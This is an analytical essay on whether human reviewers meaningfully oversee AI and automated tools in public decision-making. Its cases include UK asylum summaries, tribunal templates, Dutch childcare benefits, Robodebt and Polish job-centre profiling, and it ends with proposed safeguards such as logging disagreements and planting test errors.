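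Asylum decisions have not become faster overall. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Saving an hour of reading on each claim therefore does not guarantee quicker decisions. The figures do not show that the tools caused the slowdown, because staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed.

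### The legal opinion and the government's reply

The Open Rights Group commissioned the legal opinion and published it in March 2026. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of Cloisters Chambers and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers wrote it, according to Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*. The opinion is advice and is not binding, and the barristers could work only from what the Home Office had made public.

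In the Open Rights Group's opinion, an asylum caseworker who uses an AI summary acts lawfully if she also properly considers all the source material. She risks acting unlawfully if she relies on the summary instead, because the law requires her to consider certain facts herself, and processing by the software does not replace this.

Asylum law makes omissions especially risky. The barristers cite a Court of Appeal ruling from 2000, *Karanakaran*, which held that there is no level of probability below which evidence stops counting. The decision-maker must give each piece the weight it deserves, even if that is very little. Summarising, however, drops whatever looks minor or doubtful. If a claimant mentions once, on page 31, that the police had asked a neighbour where he was, a good summary of the interview might reasonably leave that out, but the caseworker is not entitled to ignore it. The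 barristers also cite research showing that language models can miss information in the middle of a long text.

The barristers' firmest conclusion is that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI and to show them the output. They think its failure to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". Claimants are best placed to notice an omission, such as a missing page, but giving each of them time to reply could easily add more than the 23 minutes that the tools save. The barristers also argue that the department had a duty to find out how accurate the tools were before adopting them, and that an inaccurate summary of someone's interview could breach data protection law.

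As an alternative, they suggest software that indexes the transcript. It might list the paragraphs that mention torture, for example. An index can miss a paragraph too, but it directs the caseworker to the claimant's own words.

Parts of the opinion are open to challenge. The barristers assume that the policy search tool gives no references, but users in the pilot reported getting them. They also found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, yet they quote a Home Office reply that refers to a "requirement for the full interview transcript to be reviewed".

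The government has relied on that requirement. In reply to a parliamentary question on 28 April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that caseworkers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence, and that quality checks covered whether they had done so (*Asylum*, 2026). In June, Alsherif and Deen wrote in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers did not have to verify AI output against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. A quality check on whether she read the evidence does not test whether the summary was right.

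Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that Home Office staff still do not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. The department has completed equality assessments for both tools but has not published them. It has also said it is retrospectively preparing entries for the government's public register of algorithms.

No court appears to have ruled on either tool. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics to inspect next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector had already found the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool to be "varied". The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations.

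### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal decided whether the tax authority should disclose certain documents. He summarised the papers using the judiciary's version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and explained this in his published decision. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he stated that he alone weighed the arguments.

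He chose a suitable case, a procedural dispute that he could decide on written submissions, with no hearing and no witness whose honesty he had to judge. The parties had already set out their arguments in writing, so they could see from his decision if he had missed one. An asylum claimant whose credibility is in question, or a widow who has never seen the hospital's records, is much less able to tell what a decision has missed.

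McNall had no duty to disclose his use of AI, but did so in light of a principle from earlier case law that a fair reader should be able to see that the judge brought independent judgement to the issues. The parties can see from the disclosure which task the AI did, so they know where to look for mistakes. But they cannot use it to compare the summaries with the papers, and his assurance that the summaries were accurate does not explain how he checked for omissions.

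### Decision templates in immigration tribunals

Immigration judges may use AI at a later stage, but not for analysis. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that training materials encourage them to use a restricted version of Copilot to index and summarise the evidence, build timelines and list the issues in dispute. The software can then use those issues to fill in a decision template. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, explained how it could also summarise the background, the witness statements and the arguments.

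The courts service describes a more modest tool that mainly transcribes judges' dictated decisions and plays no part in weighing evidence. The two descriptions may refer to different functions. A judge has already formed her reasons by the time she dictates them, but if the software gives her a completed list of issues, she starts from that list when working out what the parties disagree about. If the list leaves out an issue, she may write a careful decision that never deals with it.

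Judges can also use the AI to check their own draft decisions against the evidence and submissions and point out anything they have not addressed. This helps only if the AI works from the full documents, because an AI summary may omit the same material as the draft.

The same difficulty could weaken the appeal. A refused claimant appeals to a tribunal so that someone new will look at the evidence. If the caseworker and the judge both start with an AI summary of the same transcript, and both summaries cover the middle of it poorly, the second look is less independent than it seems. Tribunals are under strong pressure to use the tools because a record 104,400 asylum appeals are waiting and judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing.

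### Drafting the decision

The Legal Ombudsman has gone furthest with drafting. In the last three months of 2025 it began using an AI tool that helps write decisions on service complaints, meaning complaints about how the ombudsman itself has treated someone. Its board paper calls the tool "deployed into production" in one place and a pilot in another. The paper also mentions challenges that the ombudsman would have to address before any wider rollout, but doesn't name them.

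Service complaints are in one respect a cautious place to start using AI, because they do not settle the dispute between the client and the lawyer. But the organisation is judging its own conduct, and someone who complains that staff ignored her emails for four months may not be reassured if software drafts the reply.

The ombudsman next plans to trial AI-supported drafting with its operational teams. It hopes that AI-generated "draft templates" will make decisions more consistent, and it plans to train staff to review them. The board paper includes no error rates for the service complaints tool and no measure of how often staff changed the tool's conclusions. Without these figures, the ombudsman would have little basis for knowing whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

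The Home Office is developing an assistant to help asylum caseworkers write letters, according to an earlier answer by Norris (2026), also titled *Asylum*. Some staff may already have used other AI tools. The chief inspector, John Tuckett, reported evidence of people improperly using Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews, according to *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian magazine ZurZeit. An approved drafting tool would at least let the department keep records of what the software wrote.

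### Two approaches from North America

The barristers suggest using AI only for straightforward asylum claims that are likely to succeed, and cite Canada as an example. Its immigration department takes this approach with some visitor visas. Software can approve the eligibility part of a simple application without an officer reading it, but only an officer can refuse an application. A software mistake is therefore more likely to let someone through wrongly than to turn someone away.

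Canadian officers also use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays many applications together and helps them write notes. The department says Chinook does not contain AI. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man whose work permit application had failed argued that Chinook made the refusal unfair. The Federal Court dismissed his case, finding that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the material. It held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable on the record. This approach can catch bad reasons, but it is less likely to catch something the software made easier for the officer to overlook if the written reasons still look sound.

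The US Social Security Administration uses a system called Insight to check draft decisions on disability claims after a judge has reached a conclusion. The system flags possible errors, such as a draft that accepts limits on a claimant's movement but says she could do a job those limits appear to rule out. This prompts a second look without supplying the answer. Insight can find contradictions within a draft more easily than evidence missing from it.

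### Who reads, who writes and who records disagreement

This table covers the UK tools. "Not published" means that the body has not made the answer public in the documents discussed here.

| Tool | Does the decision-maker read the source? | Who writes the first version of the reasons? | Is disagreement with the AI recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum policy search | The caseworker should open the full policy note | The caseworker | Only if she reports a problem |
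| Asylum interview summaries | The caseworker must read the transcript, and quality checks ask about this | The caseworker | Only if she reports a problem |
| Summaries in *Evans v HMRC* | The judge checked the summaries for accuracy | AI summarised the papers; the judge did the reasoning | No |
| Immigration tribunal templates | Judicial guidance requires it | AI can fill in the background and issues; the judge writes the analysis | Not published |
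| Legal Ombudsman's service complaints tool | Not published | AI helps to write the decision | Not published |

The answers in the second column are mostly rules, and none of these bodies has published evidence of how fully people follow them. The answers in the last column are the weakest. If a caseworker finds that a summary is wrong and still decides the case correctly, there is no record of the error unless she sends an email. Without such records, the body cannot tell whether staff correct the tool every day or never question it.

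### Why a draft with a conclusion differs from a blank template

The Legal Ombudsman's phrase "draft templates" could describe two very different documents. One is a blank template, which for Joan Pickering's complaint would have PHSO's questions as headings, starting with what happened and what should have happened. If the caseworker does not know when a doctor first saw Derek, the space under the first heading stays empty, and she can see that she has more work to do.

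A full draft might begin with PHSO's decision not to uphold the complaint, then explain that nurses monitored Derek and a doctor attended. The draft has no blanks, and if the software missed the 23:40 readings, the paragraph would read just as smoothly without them.

The draft also makes the outcome it proposes less work than the alternative. A caseworker starting from a blank template writes about the same amount whether she upholds or rejects the complaint. If she starts from a drafted rejection, she can agree in a few minutes, but to disagree she must rewrite the findings, the reasons and the remedy. When her queue is long, this gives her a reason to accept a draft she finds only slightly unconvincing, in addition to any anchoring effect from reading its conclusion first.

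Writing also tests a conclusion. A caseworker who believes the trust acted promptly may change her mind when she tries to explain a gap of more than six hours and can't. She loses that test if a language model writes the explanation for her.

Drafts can make decisions clearer and more consistent, and they save typing for a caseworker who has already reached a view. A partly completed template can work too, if the software fills in only facts that nobody disputes, such as Derek's age and the name of the hospital. But it is hard to tell which facts those are. In Joan's case, software might well put the time of the doctor's visit under "background", when it is the main thing she and the trust disagree about.

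## Cases where a human was nominally in charge

The public bodies now using AI to prepare files and draft decisions have published little about how often staff disagree with it. Official investigators have examined some older systems more closely, because those systems went badly wrong and the investigators could demand internal records. Most of these systems were much simpler than a language model. But each government could point to staff who checked the results or could change them, and the records show some of the obstacles those staff faced.

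### Dutch childcare benefits: a flag without a reason

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays it in advance, often before checking the claim, and recovers any overpayment later. From 2013 the office used a statistical model to pick out the claims most likely to be wrong. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the office used applicants' nationality, and its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* describes how the model worked.

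The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office also told the regulator that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, and then those with the highest scores below that. A member of staff looked at what the parent had entered, or contacted her, and decided whether she was entitled to the money.

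A Dutch reviewer decided every flagged claim but could not see which indicators had produced the score. Withholding the indicators may help a reviewer judge a file independently, but only if she also doesn't know that the software flagged it. The Dutch reviewers knew that the system had flagged the files it sent them. If the model had reacted to a long journey to the nursery, for example, a parent could have explained in one telephone call that the nursery was next to her office, but the reviewer would not have known to ask.

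One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationality raised the score, though not by enough to trigger a check without other indicators. Nationality had some relevance, because foreign parents were entitled to claim only if they lived in the country lawfully. But the model did not test for lawful residence, so it also raised the scores of foreigners who were entitled to claim. Reviewers could not object to this because they could not see it. The office stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

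The regulator found three unlawful uses of nationality: keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality as an indicator in the model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It found the last two discriminatory as well. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A separate €3.7 million fine followed for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

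A high score could harm a parent before anyone reviewed the file, because the office could withhold the payment while the parent gathered documents. The scandal, however, was mainly about officials wrongly treating parents as fraudsters. Some parents had to repay thousands of euros. The Dutch national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later found that the office had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

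It is hard to tell how much of this harm came from the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and in two cases officials asked for the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The systems also overlapped, because being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. An office determined to be harsh would have hurt people without any software, but the model helped select which families came under review, and the reviewers lacked the information to correct its selections.

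Official assurances were also unreliable. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator complained that "very little has changed" in government use of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

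### Robodebt: a calculation the citizen had to disprove

Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used automated calculations rather than AI. It compared two sets of income records and, where it lacked detail, divided a person's total income evenly across fortnights.

Centrelink, the welfare agency, calculates benefits each fortnight and pays less when someone has earned more. The tax office's records show what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year. If the two agencies' records disagreed and the person did not supply the details, the system spread the tax office total evenly over the period of employment.

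Suppose a casual worker is employed by a firm all year but works only in the first six months, earning A$1,000 a fortnight. She claims benefits for the other six months and truthfully reports no earnings. Her total for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 for each of 26 fortnights. The system would count A$500 as her income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and could calculate that she owed money.

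The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office investigated Centrelink's automated debt system after hundreds of complaints. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the office's acting head, Richard Glenn (2017), reports that matching the records had always produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff had investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. The new system launched in July 2016, and the department expected it to carry out about 783,000 reviews in its first year, nearly 40 times as many as staff had done. Much of the saving came from no longer contacting employers. People now had to find their own payslips, some of them six years old, although the tax office told those with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

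The department also automated a judgement about people's circumstances. The law added a 10% fee to a debt when someone had no "reasonable excuse" for failing to provide information. The system charged the fee automatically to anyone who did not reply, and early letters did not mention that a reasonable excuse would exempt them. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms G, received her debt notice a few days before giving birth and then had a sick baby in hospital. By the time she could deal with the debt, the department had passed it to a collection agency.

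Staff still reviewed cases if people objected. Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the system averaged her pay from it across the whole financial year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract, but a compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided she had worked there all year. When Ms H asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get her payslips. Her debt was eventually reduced to zero.

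Human review therefore did not guarantee a sound decision, even when someone used her right to request it. In the year before the launch, the department had also applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Staff handled those cases, but under the same policy on evidence.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. He gives figures for five people who complained, whose debts fell from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210 once staff had better evidence. These cases are not typical, because people with inflated debts were the most likely to complain. Averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour. The department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low.

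He may be right that the debts were accurate, but that offers little comfort because it does not explain why the department lacked the better evidence.

Glenn made eight recommendations, mostly about clearer letters, better help and more careful rollout. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on them. But in 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal. Improving the letters and the website could not make the scheme legal, because averaged income could not by itself prove a debt under social security law. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began.

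Ombudsmen planning to use language models can learn more from the department's policy than from its software. The department treated the system's assumption as a finding unless the citizen disproved it, and stopped gathering the evidence that would have tested it. An ombudsman would do something similar if it sent Joan an AI-generated account of her husband's care and treated her silence as agreement. The software's error is a less useful guide because averaging went wrong in a predictable way that anyone who knew the rule could explain, whereas a language model may misread one doctor's note and get the next one right. Robodebt ran for years even though its error was easier to find.

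### Poland: changing one profile in 172

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. It used the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from existing records, and a job centre counsellor entered the rest after an interview. People in the third group, about a third of the total, lost access to most kinds of help and had no right to appeal against their profile.

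Counsellors had the power to change an unemployed person's profile and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to government figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the power at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people and, at that rate, would have changed one or two of their profiles.

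Counsellors had to type a justification if they changed the profile, but not if they accepted it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question.

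In its training materials, the ministry also gave counsellors a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers as a reason to change a profile. The ministry was worried that people would lie to get better help, and advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from them. It presented the power to change profiles partly as a defence against dishonest claimants. A counsellor trained this way may be less alert to mistakes by the software.

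Without an error rate, the 0.58% figure doesn't prove that counsellors rubber-stamped the results. Suppose the software produced 10,000 profiles and counsellors changed 58. They would have corrected every error if only those 58 were wrong, but fewer than 3% of the errors if 2,000 were wrong. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to assess a sample of people without seeing their profiles.

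Counsellors also influenced the result before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person one counsellor might choose "too much competition" and another "health restrictions", and each answer had its own score. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third group whatever the software calculated. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska call such workarounds invisible, because staff could get round the system without openly correcting it.

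These counsellors used their judgement, but that did not necessarily help the people they interviewed. A homeless man could lose access to training because of a counsellor's private rule, while the records showed only a computed profile. He couldn't see which answers she had entered and couldn't appeal. He might have been better off if counsellors had recorded changes more often, since each change would have come with a written reason.

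In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, according to AlgorithmWatch. *How Context Matters*, a later paper on the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. The Polish evidence supports this. Automation bias may have affected some counsellors, but a counsellor who doubted the profile also had practical reasons to accept it when she had four minutes and a warning on her screen.

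Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the system used, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work. Staff still changed very few of the system's results, which is another reason not to treat a low rate of changes as a sign of trust.

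### Copilot in police and social work

The recent cases involve general-purpose assistants, which staff can use for almost anything. In November 2025, a ban kept fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had supported the ban with intelligence that included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

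In January 2026, an interim report by Sir Andy Cooke found that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the match, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. The journal also reports that the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, who soon announced his retirement. It would be wrong to attribute the ban or the retirement to Copilot alone, because the false match was one detail in a larger dossier and there were other concerns about the force's work.

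Anyone could have looked up whether two well-known clubs had played each other, but only if they thought to check. Solicitors Journal suggests that one reason people may not check is that AI now appears inside search engines and browsers, so staff do not always realise they are using it. A rule that staff must verify AI output does not help if the output looks like an ordinary search result when they add it to the file.

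The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which oversees the police complaints system in England and Wales, is investigating allegations in Derbyshire that a detective used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive personal data into it. The IOPC (2026) had made no findings when it announced the investigation in October.

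The force had allowed officers to use Copilot since May 2025 to draft reports and summarise information, provided they did not enter operational or personal data. Drafting a report can be hard to separate from justifying a decision. An officer who asks for help explaining why he did not arrest a suspect may want to word the reasons he already has more clearly, or he may want the software to supply them. If the allegations prove true, investigators will still need to establish whether the officer had his reasons before he used Copilot.

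In a separate statement, the IOPC (2026) warned that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear, out of date or poorly communicated. It was running two investigations into alleged AI-related gross misconduct, and knew of others that forces had handled themselves. An officer could lose his job for breaking a rule his managers had not explained. Green warned similarly about who is blamed under oversight policies.

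A social worker in an English council caught an error when she read Copilot's summary of an assessment and found that it described "something completely different". Without that check, the person she was helping might not have received the right care plan. The account is second-hand and lacks detail. It comes from an interview with a council employee in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), a study of how UK councils use AI.

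The interviewee did not explain how the social worker recognised the mistake. If she had done the assessment herself, she already knew what the summary should contain, as Sir Colin Birss did when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. A colleague who had never met the client might have believed the same summary.

### Four things a reviewer needs

A person can be formally in charge and still lack the information, time, authority or incentive to disagree. These problems often occur together, but solving one may not solve the others.

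| What was missing | Example | Why the rest would not make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Dutch reviewers could not see why the model had picked a file | More time would only have let them search longer for an unnamed problem |
| Time | Most Polish interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less | A counsellor needs to learn enough about someone to know that the profile is wrong |
| Authority | Centrelink had stopped asking employers for pay records | An officer could believe Ms H and still lack the proof the agency wanted |
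| Incentive | Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it | A counsellor who knew that a profile was wrong still had a reason to leave it alone |

In practice, the causes were harder to identify than the examples suggest. Ms H's compliance officer had her bank statements and contract but still got the dates wrong, perhaps through haste, carelessness or too strict a view of what counted as proof. The invented football match does not fit neatly under any heading, because the information was freely available. It is more likely that nobody saw a need to check.

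Most rules that require a human decision deal only with the person's authority. The caseworker in Joan Pickering's case could have full authority to uphold the complaint and still reject it because the summary left out the 23:40 readings, because she had 20 more files to finish that week, or because disagreeing with the draft meant rewriting it. The social worker who caught Copilot's mistake had at least the full assessment and enough time to read the summary.

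### How often people catch the mistake

Case reports contain far more failures than successes, because public inquiries investigate disasters and journalists seldom report that a caseworker corrected an AI summary. These reports can show that a reviewer missed something and help explain why, but not how often reviewers miss things or whether people without the software would have done better.

Complaints are no better as a measure of errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 241 complaints about Robodebt debts in the three months to January 2017. In the 2016 calendar year, the department sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people. The periods do not match exactly, but that is roughly one complaint for every 525 people sent a notice. Complaints understate the errors because some people with wrong debts never received the letters, did not understand them or paid without complaining.

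About 20% of the people the department contacted under Robodebt turned out to owe nothing, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn objected that these people had only been asked to explain a discrepancy, and that the older manual process had cleared a similar share. He was right that the 20% did not measure wrong debts, but it was also not evidence that the remaining debts were correct. He suggested that the department test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied.

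Under the older process, staff investigated only about one discrepancy in 15, so they must have missed some genuine overpayments. A fair comparison between human and automated decisions would have to count those errors too, even though they wouldn't have led to complaints.

Councils seem to know even less about the tools they use now. Lyu and colleagues found that error rates and near misses rarely came up when councils discussed AI. The researchers heard the social worker's story because one of her colleagues happened to mention it in an interview. Her council would need to start counting such mistakes to know whether they happen once a year or once a day.

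## Procedures that could keep the decision with the human

Counting AI mistakes would show a council how often its tools fail, but to stop a wrong summary from shaping somebody's care plan, someone has to catch the mistake while the case is open. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects a single output before it does harm, as when Joan Pickering's caseworker changes a wrong time for the doctor's visit. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across cases, so a manager might find that the tool often misreads handwritten times and have the supplier fix it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, so an officer could suspend the tool because staff had stopped keeping the required records.

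The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists, who tried it out by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis. They did not measure whether it reduced errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists more practical measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist contains no evidence that these measures work either, so the case for each one has to come from other sources.

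### Writing down a first view

Joan's caseworker would read the main records and write two or three sentences on whether the doctor came too late before opening the AI's version. The software could lock its output until she had saved her note, which might take ten minutes. Writing the note first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A mock AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the last. On the last case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But after the people who judged first had seen the wrong assessment and had the chance to confirm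 or change their judgement, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Many people therefore reached a sound view and then gave it up. An ombudsman should keep the first view on file and ask for a reason whenever the final decision differs from it. A reviewer could then see that Joan's caseworker had first thought the wait was too long and changed her mind because of the software.

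Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right. That analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people. Still, a caseworker who confidently misread the chart might dismiss a correct time in the AI chronology.

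### Checking links and reading the key documents

If every line of the chronology links to the page it came from, the caseworker can click on "06:15, first doctor's review" and see the doctor's note. Checking entries this way catches invented entries, wrong dates and claims presented as facts, and takes perhaps 45 seconds an entry. FHIO's *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, an article for ombudsman schemes, advises caseworkers to verify AI output against the original evidence, but does not discuss how long that would take.

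Overseeing an AI system's work can easily take as long as doing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with 12 people who had experience marking students' work. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. In all four groups, most people began by marking the answers again themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and decided it would be better to focus on the answers that mattered most, such as those where a harsh mark would make a student fail.

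For a caseworker, that would mean checking the disputed night before checking the date of Derek's admission. Two of the workshop groups went further and designed screens with no accept-or-reject choice for each answer, only a button to finish the whole task. The workshops did not test whether any of these ideas helped people find more errors. Some participants liked checking the easiest answers.

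The caseworker cannot find omissions by following links, so she also needs to read some documents in full. PHSO could set a list of these documents for each type of case before the software runs. For a death in hospital, the list might include the complaint, the trust's reply, and the observation charts and notes for the disputed period. If the software chose the list, a chart that it had mistaken for part of a letter could be missing from both the list and the chronology. A fixed list also helps the caseworker notice if the trust never sent the chart. She could still miss a decisive email in a folder that nobody had thought to list.

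There is some evidence for reading the originals before the summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real product descriptions from Amazon, followed by customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews in varying order. The summary had more influence when people saw it first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only they could shift an opinion that people had already formed. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how far the summary had swayed them. Judging a product such as a dog leash is very different from judging a hospital's care, but the result suggests that reading the chart after the summary is still much better than not reading it, and that a caseworker's own sense of what influenced her is unreliable.

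### Sampling files and planting errors

A second caseworker could prepare one in ten accepted files from the original records and compare the result with the AI's chronology. This is the most direct way to find omissions across many cases. EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In an earlier report on oversight, EDPS (2025) warned that sampling usually finds mistakes after the harm has occurred and does nothing for people whose cases are not sampled. It suggested checking more cases where the risk is high, which for an ombudsman could mean every complaint about a death.

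The sample must include complaints that the body refused at intake, though even a few hundred will turn up only a handful of wrong refusals. Reading 200 refused complaints at half an hour each would take 100 hours. Reading alone would miss a complaint like Joan's, but investigating all 200, at perhaps seven hours each, would take 1,400 hours, or most of a caseworker's year. An ombudsman could read all 200 and investigate 20 chosen at random.

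Planted errors measure how often staff notice a mistake. A manager might take a closed case, delete the 23:40 entry from its chronology, change a time elsewhere, and give the file to a caseworker as ordinary work. The EDPS recommends such tests if they do not affect real people, so it makes sense to use closed cases. The tests may also help staff stay alert, because they make errors less rare.

The results will be rough. If caseworkers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The test should count omissions separately, because staff who catch 14 of 15 wrong times but only one of five missing entries would also score 15 out of 20. Staff may also resent being tricked, or learn to recognise the test files.

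### Recording when people disagree with the software

An ombudsman that logs only the changes its staff make to AI output will struggle to tell whether the AI influenced their decisions. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such figures are ambiguous because, when a person's own view matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. The log needs to include the caseworker's view before she sees the AI's output, the output itself and her final decision. If she changes her decision from "uphold" to "do not uphold" after the software recommends it, the log shows the software's influence. Someone would still have to examine the case to find out whether she was right to change her mind.

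Logging might take five minutes a file, but it can discourage the disagreement it is meant to record. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern in a study of a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. One entry covers Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. According to the register, the caseworker has the final say, which the researchers call a "comforting but shaky reassurance". A legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation.

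The study involved eight people, including city staff and ombudsman staff but no caseworkers, so it does not establish that these pressures were real. It does show that claiming a human has the final say proves little. The city's own assessment of the program's effect on people's rights contained no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

Public bodies should ask caseworkers for one sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree with the tool, so that both choices require the same paperwork. Managers should also use the log to evaluate the tool, not the caseworker. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes to the job-centre profiles because they feared scrutiny from above.

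### Time to disagree and practice without the tool

All these checks take time, and time pressure seems to make people rely more on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who received AI advice, found that they moved their estimates towards the AI's, and that the effect was stronger under time pressure. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. The simplest version for an ombudsman would be a limit on open cases, based on how long staff take when they do every check. This would make the queue longer than the software's supplier promised.

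A limit will not help much if managers still reward speed. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that favour rapid acceptance of AI output. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An ombudsman's staff have no profits to protect, but knowing that their managers worry about the backlog could influence them in a similar way.

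Caseworkers also need to keep the skills they use to check the tool's work. If software builds every chronology, a recruit may never learn that a gap in a very sick man's readings is suspicious. Gaube and colleagues cite research on the risk that doctors lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. An ombudsman could have each caseworker prepare one file in 20 without the tool, and have trainees start without it. The office would lose the time the tool would have saved on those files, but it could keep running during a system failure and would have unaided work to compare with the rest.

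### What the complainant learns and can ask for

A useful notice would tell Joan that software prepared the list of events, name the documents a person read in full, and enclose the list. A general statement that an ombudsman "may use AI" would give her nothing to check. With the list, she might remember a nurse taking Derek's temperature late on Saturday and ask why there is no entry for it. This safeguard catches omissions that everyone in the office has missed, if the complainant was there or knows someone who was. Writing the notice takes a few minutes, but answering a long reply from the complainant could take hours.

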